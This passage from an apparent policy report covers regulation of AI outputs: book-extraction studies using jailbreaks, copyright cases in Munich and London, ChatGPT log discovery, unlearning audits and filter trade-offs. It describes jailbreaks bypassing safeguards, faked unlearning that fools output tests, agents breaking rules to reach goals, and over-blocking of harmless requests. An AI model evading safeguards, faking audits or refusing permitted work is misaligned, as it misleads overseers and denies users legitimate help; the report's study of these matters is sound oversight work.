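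|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

Each row comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. The method extracted nearly all of *1984* from Claude too, but most of the tests on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. It recovered none of the control, a novel published in July 2025.

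Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four developers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, and the study mentions no reply from xAI. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, though it may have been retiring an old model. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

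A third study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), is more contested. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 the kind of extra training that customers can buy. The models then produced passages from books that were not in the extra training, including one passage of more than 460 words. The study reports that they reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book.

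Cooper accepts the long passages but rejects the headline figure, because it counts matches as short as five words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the book, from which a capable model could have rebuilt some short phrases. In 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the study reported that the model had reproduced 20 to 51 percent of the book, although no answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Liu and colleagues say their results are well above the level expected by chance, which they estimated by comparison with unrelated books. Cooper instead wants the whole test run on books published too late for the models to have seen, as a control.

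Liu and colleagues' breakdown gives each side some support. In tests on authors whose work was not in the extra training, 77 percent of the words they counted were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in passages of more than 50. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, however, those longer passages covered 69 percent of the book.

Cooper wrote the critique because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the study in court. Cooper co-authored the other two studies, and so has the expertise to judge this one but also a stake in the stricter way of counting. A plaintiff would be safer relying on the 460-word passage, which is very hard to explain as chance, than on a percentage that the other side's expert could attack at length. Even that passage shows only what the model had retained, because it came from a retrained version that the public doesn't use.

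### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the 11 November judgment of Munich's regional court (LG München I), describes the screenshots GEMA used as evidence, which show its lawyers' chats with ChatGPT. The lawyers asked what a song's lyrics were and who wrote them, then requested the chorus or a verse. ChatGPT replied with altered versions of the lyrics.

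The lawyers used GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o. They had set up the assistants as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly. They had also switched off web search, so ChatGPT could not have looked up the lyrics. Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data, a fact outsiders usually can't establish.

The court could then compare the original lyrics with the outputs. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was a copy under German law. GEMA did not have to show where in the model each song was.

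The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. It held that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not to one who only asks for the lyrics. A company that wants to blame the user must therefore examine the prompt closely, and a tester who keeps the prompt short has a stronger case.

OpenAI must stop both kinds of copying or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also pay damages and tell GEMA how much it copied and how much money it made from doing so. An output filter could stop ChatGPT from printing the lyrics but wouldn't remove them from the model, so by the court's reasoning it would end only one of the two infringements.

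*Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that the court relied on small fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, which is shorter than researchers' usual minimum. The objection is weaker here than it would be if the model's training data were unknown, because the lyrics were in the training data and the prompts revealed little more than the title. Still, GEMA could easily have strengthened its case by asking the same questions about songs released after the model's training. If ChatGPT had made up lyrics for those songs, chance would have been an even less plausible explanation for the lyrics it got right.

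OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the appeal as still pending at the Higher Regional Court of Munich. The EU's top court may one day have to rule on the dispute as well.

The Munich regional court applied the same idea to music without waiting for the appeal. In LG München I (2026), decided on 31 July, it ordered Suno, whose AI model generates songs, to stop storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth in the model. GEMA's testers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but nothing about the melody. They then compared the resulting music with the original songs.

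They entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times for each song, and GEMA picked the output that showed the copying most strikingly. An output chosen this way can prove an infringement, but it is weak evidence of how often users get the original tune.

### Why a London court saw the model differently

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main copyright claims about training and outputs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain. The remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" in the form of the model itself.

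Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it had not. She found that the model's weights stored none of Getty's photographs and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

The two courts seem to disagree about what a model contains, but they had different evidence. The law firm William Fry notes that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright. The judge therefore did not have to decide whether recovering a photograph from the model would prove that the model contained a copy. Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, think the court might well have found a basis for infringement if the evidence had shown copies in the weights.

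Getty did win on trade mark infringement for a few outputs in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced its watermarks, as CMS explains. A watermark appears on a huge number of photographs, so a model can learn it without memorising any one of them.

The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Tobitt (2025) quotes her saying the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models".

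American courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of works it was trained on. If it is, every download of the model's weights could be a new infringement, even if nobody asks the model for those works. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases. Both find the likely result unsatisfying as policy.

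If they are right, courts will need to know how much effort an extraction took. Recovering three quarters of *Harry Potter* from Gemini for $2.44 without a jailbreak would be strong evidence. Liu and colleagues' results would be weaker evidence, because Cooper estimates that their tests on GPT-4o alone cost more than $11,000.

### Twenty million conversations

The book studies and GEMA's screenshots show what a model releases when a researcher or lawyer tries to get a particular text. They don't show that an ordinary user ever received it. In two American lawsuits over books, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges noted that the writers who sued had not shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their work, according to Ahmed and colleagues. ChatGPT's logs could provide much better evidence of what users received.

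The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in New York. OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating its evidence. Federal judge Ona Wang considered ChatGPT users' logs relevant both to that accusation and to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*. Users wrote the prompts in these logs for their own purposes, so OpenAI can't say that the Times designed them to produce an infringement.

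On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded conversations from business and education accounts and from API customers.

OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, it offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang rejected the offer. In December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not shown how users were at risk, given the removal of identifying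 details and a court order protecting the data.

Another judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it introduced a filter against reciting protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

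The plaintiffs need the whole sample to calculate a rate. Suppose they find long passages from their articles in 200 of the 20 million conversations. That is 1 in 100,000, which they could use to estimate the total for all consumer conversations in that period. If they find none, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 6.7 million, and OpenAI has a strong answer to the claim that people use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the news. If OpenAI had done the search, nobody else could have checked what it missed.

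The older logs could help show whether the filter worked. If recited articles became much rarer after OpenAI introduced it, the filter is a likely reason, though the models and their users also changed over those two years.

OpenAI's privacy objection still has some merit, because a reader may recognise someone from the details of a conversation even without a name. If the plaintiffs had run their own search on OpenAI's computers, they would have seen fewer conversations, but they would have been less likely to notice copying that the search wasn't designed to find.

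### When does a model contain personal data?

European data protection authorities must decide whether a model's weights contain personal data, a question much like the one in Munich. If they do, the law applies to the model itself as well as to its answers. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious that December. It said in Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must decide case by case and can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

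Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, which would probably include a jailbreak that circulates online.

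The developer has to be able to prove this with documents. The board expects the file to include:

- any assessment of the model's impact on data protection, or the reasons for not making one
- any advice from the company's data protection officer
- the steps taken to reduce the risk of identifying people, such as removing personal details from the training data
- the results of tests against known attacks, including attempts to make the model recite its training data
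- the information given to companies that use the model about the remaining risks.

If the developer's file doesn't show that the model is anonymous, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A tester who gets one real home address out of a chatbot doesn't need to prove how the model stored it. The address gives the authority good reason to ask for the file, and the developer then has to explain it.

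The 37-word minimum doesn't suit personal data, since an address may be only six words long. How easily the model could have guessed the answer matters more than the answer's length. A random guess would match a particular ten-digit phone number once in 10 billion attempts, whereas "she lives in Hamburg" could easily be a lucky guess. The tester can switch off web search, as GEMA's lawyers did, and ask the same question about invented people as a control. If the chatbot gives an address for every name, an occasional correct one is weak evidence of memorisation, though it may still harm the person who lives there.

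### The Italian fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2024 and announced in December. The case began after a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's challenge, the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the authority and had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it started. The Garante also alleged that OpenAI had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

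None of these charges depended on the content of a model's answers. The leaked titles came from a fault in the service around the model, and most of the other charges concerned missing records or measures. Even if the fine had been upheld, it would have shown little about how many leaked addresses or what kind of test an authority needs to prove a prohibited release.

The Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 without clearing OpenAI of the charges. According to PPC Land (2026), the court found that Italy had no right to judge the company. When a company has its main EU base in one member state, that country's authority normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base at the time of the breach, but an Irish company in its group took over ChatGPT for European users in December 2023, almost a year before the fine.

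The annulment shows that a finding can be annulled for reasons unrelated to its evidence. An authority that investigates for a year or more may lose the case because the company has moved. People who complain to their own country's authority may also have to wait for another country's authority to act.

### False statements about named people

A chatbot can also harm someone by inventing facts about them. The person has to show what the chatbot said, that it was about them and that it was false. Tests for memorisation don't help, because invented facts aren't a release of training data.

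In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and had gone to prison for 21 years. He had never been accused of any crime. The reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it hard to argue that the answer was about someone else with the same name.

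The complaint relies on EU data protection law, which also applies in Norway and requires personal data to be accurate. In an earlier complaint in Austria, noyb objected that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

Courts have been less receptive to claims about reputation. GEMA also argued in Munich that ChatGPT had harmed the songwriters by attributing its garbled lyrics to them. The court dismissed this claim. MME reports that the court did not consider the alterations a serious enough interference with the writers' professional lives.

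In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had produced the statement, but the host could not prove negligence or any damage. The only person known to have read it was a journalist who soon realised it was untrue, and ChatGPT had warned users that it makes mistakes. The accuracy rule requires less proof, because a false statement can breach it even if nobody believed the statement.

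## How is a repair checked, and what does strict enforcement cost?

A developer can respond to a finding by adding a filter, destroying the model or doing something in between. It may choose the remedy itself or promise one to a regulator, or a court may impose one. Outsiders can check some remedies with an ordinary account and others only with the developer's help.

| Remedy | How an outsider could confirm it | What could still be wrong |
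|---|---|---|
| New or stricter filter | Send new requests of the same kind to the public product | The model underneath can still make the release |
| Retraining the model to refuse | Test the model with its filters switched off | It may refuse only wordings like those in its training |
| Removing data from the model | Compare the model's internals before and after | The model may hide the data without losing it |
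| Limiting a feature | Try the feature in every app, website and type of account | It may survive somewhere else, as Grok's did in its standalone app |
| Withdrawing the model | Try to reach it directly and through hosting companies | Downloaded copies keep working |
| Deleting the model | Inspect storage and backup records, or rely on the company's signed statement | Nobody can prove that no copy exists |

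Withdrawal is easy to confirm when the developer runs the model itself. When Anthropic disabled Fable in June 2026, any customer could see that it was gone. The company had earlier resisted officials' requests to withdraw it voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The terms of its return are harder to check because the reported commitments don't include a test that the safeguards must keep passing. Anthropic reportedly committed to work with the government on protocols and to tell it about malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues report that the commerce secretary's letter reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

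### Orders to delete a model

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, has the longest record of ordering companies to destroy models. In 2019 it told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. Its settlement with the photo storage company Everalbum required the company to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and models it had built from users' pictures. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm developed with it.

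These cases were about how companies obtained data, so they are a better precedent for a model that has memorised home addresses than for one that answers a question about nerve agents. Deleting a general-purpose model because of one dangerous answer would also take it away from everyone who uses it lawfully.

Outsiders have mostly had to trust companies' claims that they deleted their models. Everalbum had to file a compliance report after one year, which the FTC promised to make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. In April 2026 the facial recognition company Clarifai certified that it had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that nobody outside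 the company knows whether the models survive in some other form. OkCupid gave Clarifai the photos in 2014, so the models could have been in use for years.

The FTC has since moved away from this remedy. Neither its March 2026 settlement with OkCupid nor a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data required any deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

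The FTC is also reviewing its old orders. Inside Privacy explains that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to modify or set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC first set aside its order against the writing tool Rytr. A company that has already deleted its model would gain little from such a review, but one that is negotiating a settlement now has less reason to fear a deletion order.

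### Has the data really gone?

Retraining a large model from scratch without a particular song or address is very expensive. Developers can instead try "unlearning", which alters the finished model to remove the influence of selected data. If the Munich judgment against OpenAI survives its appeal, someone may have to check whether a model still contains nine sets of lyrics, and prompting the model for them won't be enough.

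Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed how a dishonest company could fake the result. They worked with image classifiers, which are much simpler than chatbots. To fake forgetting a whole category, such as one person's face, they adjusted only the model's last step, so that its answers for that category looked confused. To fake forgetting individual pictures, they left the model unchanged and added a gate that recognised those pictures and returned answers borrowed from similar pictures the model had never seen.

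Tests that looked only at outputs accepted these fakes about 97 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues also compared the original and altered models' intermediate calculations, using data that the model was supposed to keep as a control. This check rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes. But it requires a copy of the original model and assumes that the company hasn't tampered with the system that displays the internals.

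Some methods called unlearning don't remove information from the model, even when the company is honest. A developer may add a hidden instruction not to discuss a person, or change how the model picks its words. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an auditor with white-box access can undo either change and recover the information, because the underlying model is the same. These methods may satisfy a rule about what the model outputs, but not a rule about what it stores.

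No method of removing data from a language model is yet easy for an outsider to verify. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compared eleven methods and found none that did all four of the following: forget the data, keep the model useful, resist attempts to detect what it had trained on, and give an auditor clear evidence of the removal. The study proposes a method that does better by building in a signal that only the auditor can read.

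### Why retesting the reported prompts proves little

Suppose Halden announces that it has repaired its app. The charity sends its second wording another 20 times and gets 20 refusals. That wording used to work 14 times out of 20, so Halden has changed something. But it may have blocked only that wording, which it had seen in the charity's report.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak that led to Fable's June withdrawal, and that a new filter blocks their technique in over 99 percent of cases. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests or describe how much the wording varied. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Their results would be more useful to an outsider than Anthropic's summary.

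For Halden, the AI Office could ask a tester who has had no contact with the company to write 100 new wordings that exploit the same weakness. The tester would try each one on photographs of three consenting adults. If the app refuses all 300 requests, counting them as 100 trials is safer than counting them as 300, because the app may treat all three photographs alike. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate for similar wordings.

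The tester should run the same requests on the old version of the app. If that version also refuses nearly all of them, the test was too easy and can't be used to judge the repair, so a regulator has good reason to order the developer to keep a copy of the faulty version. The tester should also include harmless requests, because an app that blocks everything would otherwise pass. Most of the wordings should stay secret so that the tester can reuse them.

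#### Checking again after each update

A later update can undo a repair. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, while several other families showed no clear change. The scenarios tested whether agents break rules to reach a goal, so the figures don't measure prohibited releases. Still, a customer or regulator can't assume a newer model is safer.

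*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh one. The fixed set shows what changed, and the fresh set makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. On the fixed set, the tester counts how many outcomes change type, for example from a refusal to an answer. If 40 of 1,000 change, people need to read those 40 to see whether the update made things better or worse. The count misses cases where the model still answers but the answer is more dangerous, so a grader must also check the content.

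Somebody has to decide which updates are big enough to require a new test. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A jump in ability or a marked change in refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation, and a change to a filter, hidden instruction or other component would require disclosure. For a repaired safeguard, the last trigger is probably the most useful, because a developer can loosen a filter without changing the model.

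Halden should also sample real requests each month and count both the attempts to get forbidden images and the forbidden images produced. If the number of forbidden images falls by 90 percent because most abusers have moved to another app, the filter may be no better than before.

### What a filter costs everyone else

A stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests too, and harmless requests are far more common than forbidden ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 forbidden ones. If its filter catches 95 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, it blocks 950 forbidden requests and 50,000 harmless ones.

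| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 10,000,000 | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |

The filter blocks 950 prohibited releases and 50,000 harmless requests, or about 53 harmless requests for each prohibited release. Fewer than 2 percent of the people it blocks asked for anything forbidden, so a company that suspended everyone who triggered the filter would mostly punish innocent users.

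Suppose the developer now tightens the filter until it catches 99 percent of the forbidden requests but wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others. It stops 40 more releases but blocks 150,000 more harmless requests, or 3,750 for each extra release it stops. That might be justified if the releases are working recipes for a nerve agent, but it would be absurd if they are song lyrics.

A second check can clear most of the wrongly blocked requests while letting through few forbidden ones. If a slower, more careful grader reviews the 50,950 requests that the first filter blocked, clears 90 percent of the harmless ones and mistakenly clears 2 percent of the forbidden ones, the system still stops 931 forbidden releases but blocks only 5,000 harmless requests. The second check requires more computing power and adds delay.

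The 95 percent figure can also overstate how well the filter works, because people can reword a blocked request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. Most harmless users whose homework questions are blocked won't try that many times.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. The system sent blocked questions to a less capable model, which is milder than refusing to answer them. In August an update cut these diversions by about 85 percent, mainly for everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but it didn't publish how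 many more the filter now misses.

#### How to measure over-blocking

A product's refusal rate doesn't show whether it refuses the right things. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models. Each set of three questions described the same task but changed the protein, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent.

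Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless questions from its rate on the most sensitive ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions without getting better at spotting the sensitive questions. Even the most sensitive questions described legitimate research, so a high score doesn't prove that a model refuses only what it should.

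An auditor also needs to know which part of the product refused a request, because retraining the model would not change what a filter blocks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one set of harmless requests that are difficult for models, a filter blocked 17.4 percent of those sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent.

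Users can't report a wrongful block if they don't know it happened. At launch, Fable had hidden safeguards that limited its help with building advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made them visible after complaints. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. Hidden ones, it said, could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. It called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff". A regulator that orders a filter could require the product to tell users when the filter blocks them.

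### Mapping what a model refuses

Tests that use harmless questions find excessive restriction only on the topics the tester thinks to include. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for refused topics without a preset list. It relies on prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. If the answer begins with a promise to list forbidden topics, the model often names some.

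The tool uses a topic from that list to ask for more topics, much as a search engine follows links from page to page. To check each topic, it has the model write six requests about it, then tries to get the model to answer them. A topic counts as refused if the model declines at least half the time.

Rager and colleagues first tried this on Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published the 36 topics in its safety training. Within 1,000 prompts the tool found about 30 of them, slightly more than the 28 found by asking the model directly. The difference was much greater with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. There the tool found refusals on Taiwan, protests, human rights and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, which direct questions had not revealed.

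The American company Perplexity had retrained that model to remove the censorship, and its own fixed test found no political censorship left. But the tool found ten groups of topics that a compressed version still refused to discuss, though the full version answered on all ten. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company was serving the compressed version to customers. Perplexity had corrected the problem by April 2025.

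An auditor could compare such a map with the law and ask the developer to justify each refused topic that no rule covers. The map can't show whether the developer intended a refusal or the model generalised too far from its training. Most popular commercial models didn't allow prefilling in 2025, so an auditor may need a regulator to make developers allow it.

### Should a developer pay for every forbidden output?

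An output rule amounts to strict liability, because the developer pays however careful it was. The alternative is to rely on safeguard rules alone.

The case for strict liability starts with the fact that a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her is harmed just as much if the app's filter matched the state of the art. The developer earns money from the product and can insure against failures or spread their cost over all its customers, while she can do neither. She also can't see the filter's error rates, so she may be unable to enforce her rights if she has to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. And a developer that has to pay for every failure has a reason to look for better protection even when it already does as much as its competitors.

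The case against strict enforcement is that no developer can avoid every failure. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic has an interest in this view, but no company has shown otherwise. The 50 releases that the filter missed in the example could cost $25 million at Minnesota's maximum penalty of $500,000 each. A large company might survive that, but a small one would probably leave the market or block far more than it needs to.

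Strict liability can make such over-blocking profitable. Suppose the developer pays €10,000 in damages for each release, equal to the harm done, while each wrongful block costs the developer 10 cents in lost business and the user €3 in wasted time. If tightening the filter from 95 to 99 percent prevents 40 releases but adds 150,000 wrongful blocks, the developer saves €400,000 in damages and loses €15,000 in business, so it tightens the filter. Its users lose €450,000, which is more than the harm avoided. If each release did €1 million of harm, the tighter filter would clearly be worth it.

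Penalizing a developer for each forbidden output it finds also gives it less reason to search its logs. A safeguard rule can encourage searching, for example by treating regular sampling and quick repairs as evidence of adequate care.

When the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, it objected to condemning a tool "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). That is a fair criticism of a ban based only on what a tester managed to produce, but it is much weaker once an output has harmed someone.

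The two rules can be combined. A songwriter or a person shown in a fake nude could claim compensation for each output, with an exception for users who provoke one to collect the money, while regulators reserve fines for inadequate safeguards. This seems better than choosing one rule for everything, provided the compensation reflects the harm. Compensation works less well for weapons instructions, which usually have no identifiable victim unless someone uses them, so enforcement there has to rely mainly on the safeguard rule.

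### Free expression, empty audits and too few experts

Critics object on free-expression grounds that companies facing heavy penalties will suppress lawful speech, and that officials who can punish outputs will be tempted to punish opinions. xAI makes a version of the first argument in its lawsuit against Minnesota, and China's rules illustrate the second. Narrow definitions partly answer the objection. A ban on realistic nudes of identifiable people without their consent, unlike a ban on "harmful content", leaves nearly all political speech unaffected.

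Regulators could also limit over-blocking directly. China's standard lets a chatbot refuse at most 5 percent of harmless test questions, but at that rate it would refuse 500,000 of the 10 million harmless requests in the example. A useful limit would have to be much lower, and outsiders would have to test chatbots on politically awkward questions. These measures would not restrain a government that wants censorship, but they would make the censorship easier to document.

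Audits could also become a formality. A company can learn the usual tests, hire an undemanding auditor and publish a certificate each year. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine leading developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, so there may be few independent results to compare with the official ones. They propose a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest, and suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some secret. A regulator could also check the auditors by giving them a version of the model with a known weakness and seeing whether they report it.

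Regulators may not have enough staff to check repairs. When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, only two of its five commissioner seats were filled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), though those vacancies don't show that the agency lacks engineers. Enforcement can also be slow. The FTC began investigating OkCupid in 2019 and settled in 2026, when most AI models from 2019 were obsolete.

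Outside experts can help regulators check repairs, although many of them depend on AI companies for work or access. Regulators can save scarce time by automating repeat tests and having people read only the results that changed.

They also need a way to decide which findings to deal with first. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. This makes sense for hacking and weapons, but it would be a poor guide to fake nudes, because the harm to the woman pictured is no smaller when other apps could have made the same image.
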